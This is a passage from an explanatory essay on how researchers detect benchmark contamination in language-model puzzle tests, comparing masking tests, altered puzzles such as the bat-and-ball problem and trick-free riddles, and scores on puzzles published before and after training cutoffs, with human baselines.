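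Majmudar and Filatova present the method as a way of finding suspicious cases, which could come from memorised answers, knowledge of the language or inference from the remaining examples. A model that has read Pali texts knows *hoti* without having seen the puzzle. In some languages a model can also build a missing word from parts that occur in other examples, which a count of whole words overlooks. In riddles about everyday life, a model may fill a gap with common sense. Abstaining does not prove that a puzzle is new to the model, because the model may have stored the answer and still follow the instruction not to use it.

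### When the tests disagree

Reddy and Karmakar used several methods on the same benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Since they had no access to the training data, they searched the web for each of 513 sampled questions. They flagged a question if the top five results contained both the exact right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the sample.

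They then hid parts of the questions from six models. In one task, each model had to reconstruct a missing wrong option, with at least half of the words matching. In the other, it had to supply one long word missing from the question. Success at either task counted as a sign of memorisation. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions, five times as many as the web search.

Reddy and Karmakar see the two methods as supporting each other because both rank the four subject groups in the same order of contamination, with science and technology highest. Two random rankings of four groups would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. However, the web search separated the lower three groups by only a few questions.

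The masking figure is probably much too high. Reddy and Karmakar treat the chance of guessing a hidden word as almost zero, as if the model picked at random from the whole vocabulary. But a model can often work out the missing word from the rest of the sentence, and a model that knows physics can guess what the wrong options in a physics question are. They did not test the models on newly written questions, which would have shown how often such guesses succeed.

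In another experiment, they asked the models about 100 other MMLU questions in their original form, fully reworded, and with key names described indirectly.

| Model | Flagged by masking | Original | Reworded | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6% | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.7% | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

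GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B had almost the same masking result, but on the reworded questions Qwen's score fell by about 14 points while GPT-4o's did not fall. The masking test alone would suggest that both models are heavily contaminated, but the rewording test would suggest that GPT-4o is not. Neither conclusion is safe, because GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which may have suited it, and with about 100 questions each score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points.

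DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the hidden options but got none exactly right, and it never supplied the missing word, which the other models did at least half the time. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it stored the content of the exam without the wording. A fault in how they collected or read its replies seems more likely, because its score of 29.2% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

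Even if a test reliably shows that a model recognises a puzzle's text, the model might have solved the puzzle without using the answer in that text. A model may also have seen a text that it cannot reproduce. GPT-3.5 could complete at most one in a hundred of the items that Golchin and Surdeanu had just trained it on.

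## Altered puzzles as a test for recall

Researchers can change a familiar puzzle so that its original answer becomes wrong, to test whether a solver recalls the answer or works it out. A solver who works from the text should give the new answer, while one who relies on recall should give the old one. The method works for both people and models, and it does not require access to training data or honest reports of prior exposure.

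*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a study of how models solve arithmetic problems in several languages, describes two effects to expect if a model recalls its answers. A small edit that changes a question's meaning should leave the answers the same, while a rewording that keeps the meaning may make the model fail. Changing the meaning is the better test because a solver who remembers the trick can apply it to a reworded puzzle, as the chat models may have done with the reworded stumpers.

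### Three changes to the bat and the ball

In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, Jan Woike gave each of 1,966 Mechanical Turk workers either the original bat-and-ball problem or one of three altered versions. A trivial version stated that the bat cost $1.00, which leaves 10 cents for the ball. Another kept the original facts but asked for the price of the bat, which is $1.05. In the third, a golden bat and a golden ball cost $5,000 together and the bat costs $4,000 more than the ball, so the ball costs $500.

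| Version | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Answers that fit the original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.5% (5 cents) | 53.2% (10 cents) | |
| Trivial | 83.5% (10 cents) | | 13.3% (5 cents) |
| Price of the bat | 20.7% ($1.05) | 18.0% ($1.00) | 18.2% (5 cents), 38.6% (10 cents) |
| New numbers | 36.6% ($500) | 57.8% ($1,000) | |

On the trivial version, 13.3% of workers answered 5 cents, the solution to the original problem. General carelessness probably explains few of these errors. In an earlier study that Woike cites, 98% of people solved an equally simple problem about a magazine and a banana. The workers scored 14.5 points lower, and the 5-cent answers account for nearly all of the difference.

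The 13.3% probably understates how many workers answered from memory, because anyone who remembered the tempting answer of 10 cents would have been right by accident. The question about the bat reveals recall of either answer, and 56.8% of workers responded to it with a price for the ball. Workers who had seen through the trick made this mistake less often. The ball's price made up 47% of the answers that fitted the correct solution and 68% of those that fitted the tempting one. Woike suggests that more reflective people notice more readily when a question has changed.

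Some of these workers may have worked out the price of the ball as a step towards the price of the bat, then forgotten to add the dollar. Woike considers such slips unlikely because people rarely answer $1.05 to the original problem. That comparison is weak, since nobody needs the bat's price to find the ball's. A better guide would be the rate of this mistake among workers who reported never having seen the problem. Woike asked every worker about prior exposure, but the main text does not report this rate.

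Response times are better evidence. Woike reports them as differences between average logarithms, apparently in base 10. If so, workers who answered $1.05 typically took 2.3 times as long as those who answered 5 cents, a large difference if the only extra step was adding a dollar. On the trivial version, workers who answered 10 cents took 1.7 times as long as those who answered 5 cents. Calculating 10 cents takes only one subtraction and calculating 5 cents takes some algebra, so most of the workers who answered 5 cents probably had not calculated it.

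Differences in workers' experience also suggest recall. On the original problem, workers who answered correctly had typically completed about twice as many tasks on the platform as those who gave the tempting answer. On the trivial version, workers who incorrectly answered 5 cents had completed about six times as many as those who answered correctly. Ability alone cannot explain this, because more able workers should do better on both versions.

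A few workers may have corrected the question on purpose. Three who saw the trivial version told Woike that it seemed to contain a mistake, and one thought it was "supposed to say the bat costs $1 MORE than the ball". Someone who answers the corrected question has recalled the original, but has also read the altered version carefully.

### What new numbers remove

These results allow a rough estimate of how much stored answers raised the score on the original problem. Woike assigned the versions at random, so about 13.3% of the workers who saw the original were presumably also ready to answer 5 cents from memory. Some of them would have solved it anyway. Among Haigh's volunteers, 41% of those who had not seen the problem solved it. With k = 0.133, a = 1 and s = 0.41, the formula for inflation gives

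0.133 × (1 − 0.41) = 0.078, or about 8 points.

The version with new numbers gives a second estimate, because remembering "5 cents" doesn't help solve it. Workers solved it 6.9 percentage points less often than the original (95% confidence interval about 1 to 13). The two estimates agree well, but both are rough. The new numbers may be harder to work with, and workers who remembered the answer may have been better solvers than Haigh's volunteers.

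Neither estimate includes the benefit of having learned the method, which also works with new numbers. The response times suggest that people who solved the new version did more work than those who solved the original. Correct answers took about 2.5 times as long as the tempting answer on the new version, compared with 1.3 times on the original.

In 2018, Woike gave 700 workers all three CRT problems, followed by a version of each with new numbers. The average score fell from 1.93 to 1.60 out of three. This looks like a measure of recall, but the results for each problem suggest otherwise:

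| Problem | Solved only the original | Solved only the new version | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 69 | 11 | −8 points |
| Machines | 11 | 22 | +2 points |
| Lily pads | 189 | 6 | −26 points |

In the original lily-pad problem, a patch doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake (day 47). In the new version, the patch takes 40 days, and the question is when it covered a quarter (day 38). Asking about a quarter adds a step, so the problem that caused most of the fall had also become harder. Nearly a third of the workers gave an answer that belonged to the original question, which they had seen at most a few minutes earlier.

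An earlier experiment with 100 Mechanical Turk workers compared the CRT with a version that used different stories. Experience of online studies correlated at 0.23 with scores on the familiar test and at 0.04 with scores on the new one, a statistically significant difference. Haigh mistakenly reports the first figure as 0.79, which was the correlation between the two tests. Experience therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in familiar scores (0.23²), not the 62% that Haigh's figure would imply. In Woike's 2018 experiment, experience correlated at 0.25 with scores on the familiar test and at 0.17 with scores on the altered one, so changing the numbers in the puzzles reduced the advantage of experience without removing it.

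Experience with these problems did not protect people from other tricks. In 2019 Woike asked about 1,000 workers two new trick questions. One described a baguette divided by four cuts into equal pieces 18 cm long, and asked how long the pieces would be with eight cuts. Four cuts make five pieces, so the baguette is 90 cm long, and eight cuts would make nine pieces of 10 cm. Many more workers gave the tempting answer of 9 cm than the correct one, even though they had just answered several other trick questions. Knowing the bat-and-ball problem seems to have helped these workers mainly with that problem.

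### Riddles without their trick

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Bella Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton University took 30 riddles from the web and changed a few words in each so that a straightforward answer would be correct. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. In another original, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away, because the other end of the rope is not tied to anything. In the altered version, the food is 3 metres away.

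Nine models each answered all 60 items ten times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 240. Each of the 100 human participants answered three genuine and three altered riddles and briefly explained each answer, with no time limit. The researchers also asked the models to complete each genuine riddle from its first 40%.

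| | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Genuine riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
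| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |

Over both kinds of riddle, the models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%. A benchmark that mixed the two kinds equally would therefore show almost no difference between people and models, although the two groups made opposite mistakes. The result would depend on the mix. If p is the share of altered riddles, the scores are equal when

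84.9(1 − p) + 50.7p = 50.5(1 − p) + 80.5p, so p = 34.4 / 64.2 = 0.54.

With fewer altered riddles than that, the average model wins, and with more, people win.

The scores in the table also count unintended answers that make sense. When Fascendini and colleagues accepted only the intended answers, people solved 36.7% of the genuine riddles and 77.4% of the altered ones. The human score on genuine riddles therefore depends heavily on which answers are accepted, but people did better on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones under either rule, while the models did worse on the altered ones.

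### Recall or a habit of looking for tricks

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models' errors were linked to memory. For each model and riddle, they measured how closely the model's completion matched the real text. An increase of one standard deviation in this overlap multiplied the odds of solving the genuine riddle by 1.43, which would raise an 85% chance to 89%. The same increase multiplied the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance to 43%.

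These opposite effects are good evidence that memory plays a part, since an able model should do better on both versions. They are small compared with the 34-point gap between genuine and altered riddles, but the completion test may have missed much of what the models had memorized. Every model could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo, but no model could complete some of the others.

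Across eight of the nine models, the drop in accuracy grows with the share of riddles completed. The three models that completed 10% or fewer dropped by 17 to 23 points, the four that completed 27% to 30% dropped by 39 to 47 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 43%, dropped by 63. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Opus but dropped by only 10 points. A model can therefore recall a riddle well and still detect that it has changed, so a high score on altered riddles does not show that the model solved the originals without recall.

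A model can also get an altered riddle wrong without repeating the stored answer. For example, it might read that the cowboy left on Monday and reply that the horse is called Monday. That answer is new, but it applies the familiar trick where none is needed. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% involved an inventive reading of this general sort. Fascendini and colleagues did not report how many of these errors repeated the original answer, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the models were recalling an answer or over-using a type of trick. Qwen completed only one riddle in 30 but still missed about half of the altered ones, which suggests that over-use matters.

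The bat-and-ball problem separates the two more clearly because its stored answer is a specific number. In the cowboy riddle, the stored answer that the horse is called Sunday can be marked correct under the more lenient rule, because a horse with that name can still leave on a Monday.

The wording of the altered riddles may encourage models to look for tricks. Nine of the 30 still ask how something is possible, which suggests there is a puzzle to explain. Another offers a door to "a room of nothing" as the safe choice, though a cautious reader might suspect that the room has no air. People given the same wording still solved 80.5% of the altered riddles. But each person saw a mixture of genuine and altered riddles, so they could learn that some had no trick, whereas the models received each riddle separately.

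One could also defend the models' behaviour as sensible, since text that looks like a riddle nearly always has a trick, and a user who types a slightly altered version may have misremembered it. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a model which relies on this pattern is still not checking what the question requires. Their reply is persuasive for a benchmark, because a solver that answers as if every question had a trick will do better on genuine riddles for reasons that have little to do with understanding them.

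### How many people knew the riddles

Fascendini and colleagues removed 8 human trials for familiarity. Even if all 8 were among the 300 human trials with genuine riddles, they made up less than 3% of those trials. By comparison, 43% of Haigh's volunteers had already seen the bat-and-ball problem. But many of the riddles Fascendini and colleagues used are at least as widely known as the CRT, including the one that asks what has cities but no houses (a map).

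The researchers do not say how they asked about familiarity. If they relied on participants to mention it in their written explanations, they would have missed most cases. People may also have forgotten where they heard a riddle, or seen no reason to mention one they had known since childhood. The low count is therefore weak evidence that participants worked the riddles out.

The scores do set a limit on undetected recall. Only 36.7% of the answers to genuine riddles matched the planned answer, so at most about that share can have come from people who remembered it and gave it. Suppose that the true share was 20%. Then n, the accuracy of everyone else under the more generous marking, satisfies

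0.20 + 0.80n = 0.505, so n = 0.38.

If the people who already knew their riddle would otherwise have done no better than the rest, the human baseline without recall would be 38%, about 12 points below the published score. The average model's lead over people on genuine riddles would then grow from 34 points to 47, before any correction for the models' own recall.

Scores on the altered riddles depend much less on this screening. A participant who remembered the original answer would usually gain nothing and might do worse. Knowing the original could help someone spot the changed detail, but most of the altered questions are easy enough without it. The human score of 80.5% is therefore a more trustworthy baseline than the 50.5%, though it measures careful reading more than skill at riddles.

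### Making a puzzle easier or harder

How well an altered puzzle measures the effect of recall on a score depends on its difficulty. If the new version is as hard as the original, as with the golden bat and ball, the drop in accuracy estimates how much recall helped. A version without the trick is much easier, so an error suggests interference from the original, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the solver could have handled the trick unaided. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86% on altered riddles therefore can't be used to estimate how many unaltered ones it would have solved without prior exposure. If the new version is harder, accuracy may fall only because of the added difficulty.

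Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found a way to check that models could solve the easier version. They made 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing as few characters as possible. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

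Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts changes by 0 or 3. For a single colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must be a multiple of 3 at the start. In the original puzzle the differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. They can pair off with the 15 yellow ones, which turns every chameleon maroon, so the answer is yes.

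A model that still answers "no" may have recalled the original, or may be unable to solve even the easy version. To separate these explanations, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles in new settings, keeping the logic the same. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever supporters of two different teams meet. Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles than on the versions that resembled the famous ones. Since the logic was the same, the resemblance probably caused some of the errors.

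Malek and colleagues also noticed that models reused steps from the solution to the harder puzzle. This differs from recalling an answer, since a model may calculate correctly with a method that no longer applies. Some people do something similar with the bat-and-ball problem. In Woike's 2019 survey, 62.7% of those who had seen the problem before said they had memorised how to calculate the answer, and 41.3% of them still answered 10 cents.

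*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a benchmark of 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. Each pair consists of an original problem and an altered version that needs a new method. The researchers ruled out changes to the numbers alone, because models handle those well. In one original, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after 300/130 (about 2.3) hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

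The 25 model configurations they tested scored an average of 52 points lower on the altered problems. OpenAI's o1, for instance, fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. Part of the problem was that 32 of the altered questions had no solution, and o1 recognised this only 13.8% of the time. Without those questions its score would still have been only about 34%:

(0.299 × 158 − 0.138 × 32) / 126 = 0.34.

Yan and colleagues considered whether the models had mistaken the changes for typing errors, as three of Woike's workers did. They told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised scores on the altered problems by about 5 points on average, and by 11 for o1. This mistake therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not most. The instruction also lowered scores on the originals slightly, because some models read ordinary wording too strictly.

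Another result doesn't fit the idea that the models simply copy answers. When the researchers showed nine of the models the original problem with its solution before asking the altered one, accuracy rose by about 5 points on average. If the models were just repeating the nearest familiar answer, having that answer in the prompt should have lowered accuracy. The example may instead have drawn attention to what had changed. With both the example and the instruction about literal wording, o1 reached 49.4%, still far below its score on the originals.

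These results are hard to interpret without human scores. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that brain teasers often trick people, but their main results include no human group. People can also do badly on altered puzzles. When Woike changed the bat-and-ball problem to ask for the price of the bat, the share of correct answers was less than half that for the original.

Human scores matter even more when an alteration introduces a new difficulty. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. They say the changes preserve the reasoning but also make the questions as trivial as possible, and one of their examples seems to do neither. In it, a dog crosses a river without a bridge or getting any fur wet. The river is frozen in the familiar puzzle, but in this version the day is hot and it is raining heavily. A follow-up question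 is whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. The intended answer is apparently that the dog has no fur to get wet.

A model that replies "the river is frozen" to this puzzle may have recalled the familiar answer, or it may have rejected a bald dog as too strange. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that models do much worse than people on their altered puzzles, but they report no human scores in their main text, so readers can't tell how many people would have thought of the bald dog.

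### Models that reason before answering

Evidence from 2025 is mixed on whether models notice a changed detail more often when they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The cleanest comparison in RoR-Bench is between the same model with and without extended reasoning. On the altered problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with it and 26.8% without, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8% with it and 21.4% without. On the original problems, extended reasoning raised their scores by about 3 and 8 points respectively, so it helped more where the familiar method still worked.

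Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found larger benefits from reasoning. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 59.7% of their altered puzzles, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 10 points. These comparisons are between different models, so differences in training or size may explain part of the gains.

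Reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar puzzle after it has noticed the change, at least in one example. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the original, the rabbits breed every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population stays the same. A model without extended reasoning gave that answer. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and returned to the usual sequence.

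The 2026 results in *The Riddle Riddle* leave the effect of reasoning unclear. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used extended reasoning, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen and left the others on their default settings. Malek and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model, so it and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have reasoned before answering. If both did, reasoning alone cannot explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of the altered riddles and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47%. The newer model may be better at interpreting such questions in general, or its training may have included altered riddles.

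## Comparing puzzles from before and after a model's training

Altering a puzzle can change its difficulty as well as its answer. Another test for contamination compares a model's scores on unaltered puzzles published before and after its training cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, no text entered its training data. A model can't have trained on a puzzle that nobody had written yet, so if contamination inflates its scores, it should do worse on the later puzzles.

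The method began with programming problems. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT models on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical exercises. The models' success depended on a problem's release date and on its popularity on GitHub, where programmers share code. The researchers took both trends as strong evidence of contamination. Popularity is a useful second measure because popular problems have more copies for a model to train on, but they may also be easier.

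Let s(old) and s(new) be the accuracy a model would have on each group of puzzles without any prior exposure. If it knows none of the new puzzles, then

old score − new score = [s(old) − s(new)] + inflation of the old score

Researchers can measure only the gap between a model's scores on puzzles published before and after its training cutoff. To treat that gap as inflation, they must assume that the old and new puzzles are equally difficult, that the stated cutoff is accurate, and that none of the new puzzles are reposts of old ones.

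### Where the assumptions fail

A change in difficulty can look like contamination. Suppose that a model solves 80% of easy puzzles and 40% of hard ones, regardless of their date. If 70% of the old puzzles are easy but only 45% of the new ones are, the model scores 68% on the old puzzles and 58% on the new, a 10-point drop even though it hasn't memorized any of them.

The old and new puzzles should at least come from the same source. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo's solve rate on cryptic crosswords, whose clues hide a definition inside wordplay, varied widely by source. Among clues published after May 20, 2024, it solved 61.6% of those from Lovatts, a puzzle publisher, but only 18.5% of those from *The Guardian*. It solved 18.7% of older *Guardian* clues, so comparing clues from the same newspaper showed no sign of contamination. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a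 test of how well models understand online discussions, compares Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 with Hacker News threads from early 2026. Models did not do consistently better on the older threads, but a difference between the two sites could have hidden an advantage.

Stated cutoffs are only a rough guide to what a model has trained on. *Dated Data* (2024) found that the effective cutoff for a given source often differs from the stated one. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its newer releases contain a lot of older text. The filters that remove duplicates can also miss old copies of a page. A model may therefore have trained on very little text from the last months before its stated cutoff.

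Asking a model about recent events doesn't reliably show when its training data ends. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. On one group of questions, 12 of 16 models gave only the pre-reform answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. Such a model may have been trained on text about the reform and still give the older facts by default.

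A model can also be exposed to a puzzle before its public date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a developer may have private access to material before its release. This is unlikely for a riddle on a hobbyists' forum, but an old riddle can easily reappear there under a new date. The crossword researchers checked their new clues' answers against 665,497 answers from other collections and removed two duplicates. If a model has already memorized some of the "new" puzzles, the drop in its accuracy from old puzzles to new ones understates how much prior exposure inflated its score on the old ones.

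### Nine models on Puzzling Stack Exchange

The most recent large test of this kind is *Puzzling-Bench*, published in November 2026. It contains 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a forum where people post puzzles they already know the answer to and mark the reply that solves them. The puzzles were posted between May 2014 and June 2026, and each has an accepted answer. They include riddles, ciphers, wordplay and mathematics.

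For their main comparison, the researchers drew 200 text-only puzzles at random and added all 56 eligible puzzles from May and June 2026. One puzzle was in both groups, for a total of 255. Of these, 163 date from 2020 or earlier and 36 from 2021 to April 2026. The models had no search tools. Claude Opus 4.8 graded any answer that did not match the reference exactly. Using two other models as judges changed no overall score by more than 1.6 points.

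| Model | Stated training cutoff | 2020 or earlier | May–June 2026 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | April 2026 or earlier | 63.6% | 56.0% | 7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | April 2026 or earlier | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 61.3% | 53.6% | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | April 2026 or earlier | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18.4 |
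| Claude Haiku 4.5 | April 2026 or earlier | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 15.8 |

All nine models did worse on the newest puzzles. These declines are weaker evidence of contamination than nine independent results would be, because the models answered the same 56 puzzles and tended to fail the same ones. When GPT-6.1 Sol failed a puzzle, Opus 5.5 failed it 73% of the time, compared with 28% overall. A few unusually hard puzzles in May and June could have lowered all nine scores.

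Each drop has a standard error of about 8 points. According to the researchers, only the three largest drops (Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5) are more than twice their standard error. Two of those three models have a stated cutoff of June 2026, so the new puzzles may have been in their training data. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of a change in difficulty.

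Missing answers add to the uncertainty. Kimi K3 timed out or returned nothing on 26 of the 255 puzzles, and the published scores leave those out. Its score of 53.5% on the new puzzles matches 23 correct answers out of 43, which implies that 13 of the 26 missing answers were to new puzzles. Counting every missing answer as wrong would lower its score on the new puzzles to 41% and roughly double its drop, to about 20 points. The researchers found that models time out most on the puzzles that are hardest for them, so leaving out these puzzles inflates the slower models' scores.

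### What the later cutoffs reveal

The three models with a June cutoff make a rough control group. They and the other six faced the same change in difficulty, but only the six should have been unable to train on the new puzzles. If exposure to the old puzzles caused the drops, the six should have dropped further. In fact they dropped by 10.6 points on average, and the three by 15.4:

estimated effect of exposure = 10.6 − 15.4 = −4.8 points

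Seeing a puzzle in training should not make a model worse at it, so the negative figure suggests that something else caused much of the drop. Harder recent puzzles and chance explain the pattern at least as well as contamination does.

However, the comparison is too weak to rule out contamination. Judging by how much the models within each group differ, the estimate of −4.8 points has a standard error of about 5.6, so a true exposure effect of 6 points would be within two standard errors of the estimate. The three control models also had drops ranging from 6 to 24.5 points, and replacing one of these models could reverse the result.

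The control group may not have seen the new puzzles either. A puzzle posted in May or June 2026 had little time to spread to other sites before a June cutoff, and *Dated Data* suggests that recent text was scarce in the training data. If the three models had seen none of the 56 puzzles, then none of the nine had, and comparing the two groups would not show the effect of exposure. That still would not explain why the three dropped further.

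A larger run with Sonnet 5 supports the idea that newer puzzles are harder. The model solved 52.6% of 749 puzzles from 2020 or earlier, but only 43.1% of 130 from 2021 to 2024. The 9.5-point difference is about two standard errors, and the model's cutoff cannot explain it because all of these puzzles appeared before then. Contamination could still contribute, because older puzzles have had longer to spread across the web. The other models provide little evidence that difficulty has risen steadily, since six of the nine did better on the 36 puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on the oldest ones.

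The researchers also tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 100 image puzzles with the images removed. A model that had memorized the answers to old puzzles could often have solved those without the images. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 25.5% of the puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 31.6% of those posted after its cutoff. This counts against widespread recall, though only 20 of the puzzles were new, and the text of an image puzzle may be too vague to trigger recall of the answer.

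A fixed threshold would not resolve this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes software that warns when scores before and after a cutoff differ by more than five points, but says there is no evidence that the threshold detects exposure. All nine models here would trigger the warning, including the three that may have trained on the new puzzles.

### The Sunday Puzzle

National Public Radio in the United States broadcasts a new puzzle every Sunday, and listeners have until Thursday to send in an answer. In one puzzle, listeners had to name a seven-letter food that becomes two synonyms when its first letter moves to fifth place. The answer is "brisket", which becomes "risk" and "bet".

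Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025), in *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, collected 594 of these puzzles from thirteen years of transcripts. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 61%. Wu and colleagues thought it quite likely that the models had trained on the transcripts, so they compared accuracy on puzzles from before and after December 2024. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the models' differences in accuracy by size and checks whether they mostly go in the same direction. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

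This is weak evidence that contamination was absent. The published figures fit a test on nine models, but as with Puzzling Stack Exchange, the models all answered the same new puzzles, so their results were not independent. The newest model in the study dates from March 2025, and with one puzzle a week there were probably fewer than 20 new ones. With 15, the standard error for a model that solves half of them is

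√(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) = 0.13, or 13 points.

Even a large effect could have gone unnoticed.

### Connections and cryptic crosswords

Daily games supply new puzzles faster. In Connections, from *The New York Times*, players sort 16 words into four groups of four. *nyt-connections*, by the developer lechmazur, tested models on 651 of these puzzles, with up to four misleading words added to each, and reported scores on the newest 100 separately. In April 2025, o1-pro scored 82.5% on the full set and 81.5% on the newest 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 49.8%. Scores for some weaker models dropped more. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 17.8% on the full set and 12.0% on the newest 100.

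lechmazur warns that the earliest puzzles were easier, so a drop need not mean that a model had stored answers. The warning makes the small drop for o1-pro more informative. Easier old puzzles and contamination would both have lowered its score on the newest puzzles relative to the full set, yet the difference was only a point. One way to explain this without ruling out contamination is that o1-pro had trained on some of the newest puzzles too, because lechmazur chose the same 100 for every model regardless of its cutoff.

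Later that year, *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) used 31 Connections puzzles published from May 2025 onwards, along with other new text problems. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the team ran it once on the text problems, and it solved most of them. Some had been online for a few months by then, so the team could not rule out contamination, although the model did similarly well on newer prompts. Benchmarks that regularly add new puzzles avoid this problem.

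Cryptic crosswords provide the strongest recent results. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a system that combines models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Between May and October 2026, the system attempted 132 crosswords from *The Times*, all published after its models' stated cutoffs, and solved 3,844 of 3,876 clues (99.2%). In October it entered the newspaper's annual championship alongside the human contestants. It solved all seven puzzles without an error and was faster than any person in each round. Only two of the five human finalists made no mistakes in the final.

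GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in the system, also solved all seven championship puzzles on its own in each of three attempts. People and models received the same unpublished puzzles on the same day, so neither could have known the answers in advance. Since scores are this high on new puzzles, contamination can explain little of the scores on older ones. The full system could look up answers from past crosswords, but without that feature it answered only one fewer clue correctly in a separate test of 463.

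### Separating difficulty from exposure

When a model's scores are further from perfect, the most useful addition is a human score for both the old and the new puzzles. If people found the new ones harder too, researchers could subtract the human drop from the model's:

estimated effect of exposure = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

In Hu and colleagues' study of Chinese sayings, the Chinese models scored 24 points lower on the new sayings and people scored 3 points lower. Subtracting the human drop leaves about 21 points. *Puzzling-Bench* has no comparable human scores. If people had also scored 10 points lower on its newest puzzles, subtracting their drop would leave almost nothing of the average drop for the six models with earlier cutoffs.

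People may also know the old puzzles. If prior exposure raises the human score on them by 5 points, the subtraction wrongly removes 5 points of the model's inflation. The human scores therefore need the same screening as any other baseline.

Existing records of human performance are imperfect but useful. For Connections, lechmazur cites official data showing that players solved about 71% of puzzles on average between December 2024 and February 2025, ranging from 39% on the hardest day to 98% on the easiest. Some of those players had probably looked up the answers, which news sites post the same day. TechRadar's *NYT Connections hints and answers for Sunday, November 22 (game #1260)* (McLaren, 2026) is one example. For the Sunday Puzzle, transcripts often include the number of listeners who sent a correct answer, such as 370 for one puzzle and 500 for another, but not the number who tried.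 For crosswords from *The Times*, a better measure is the SNITCH, an index of difficulty based on the times and errors of experienced solvers.

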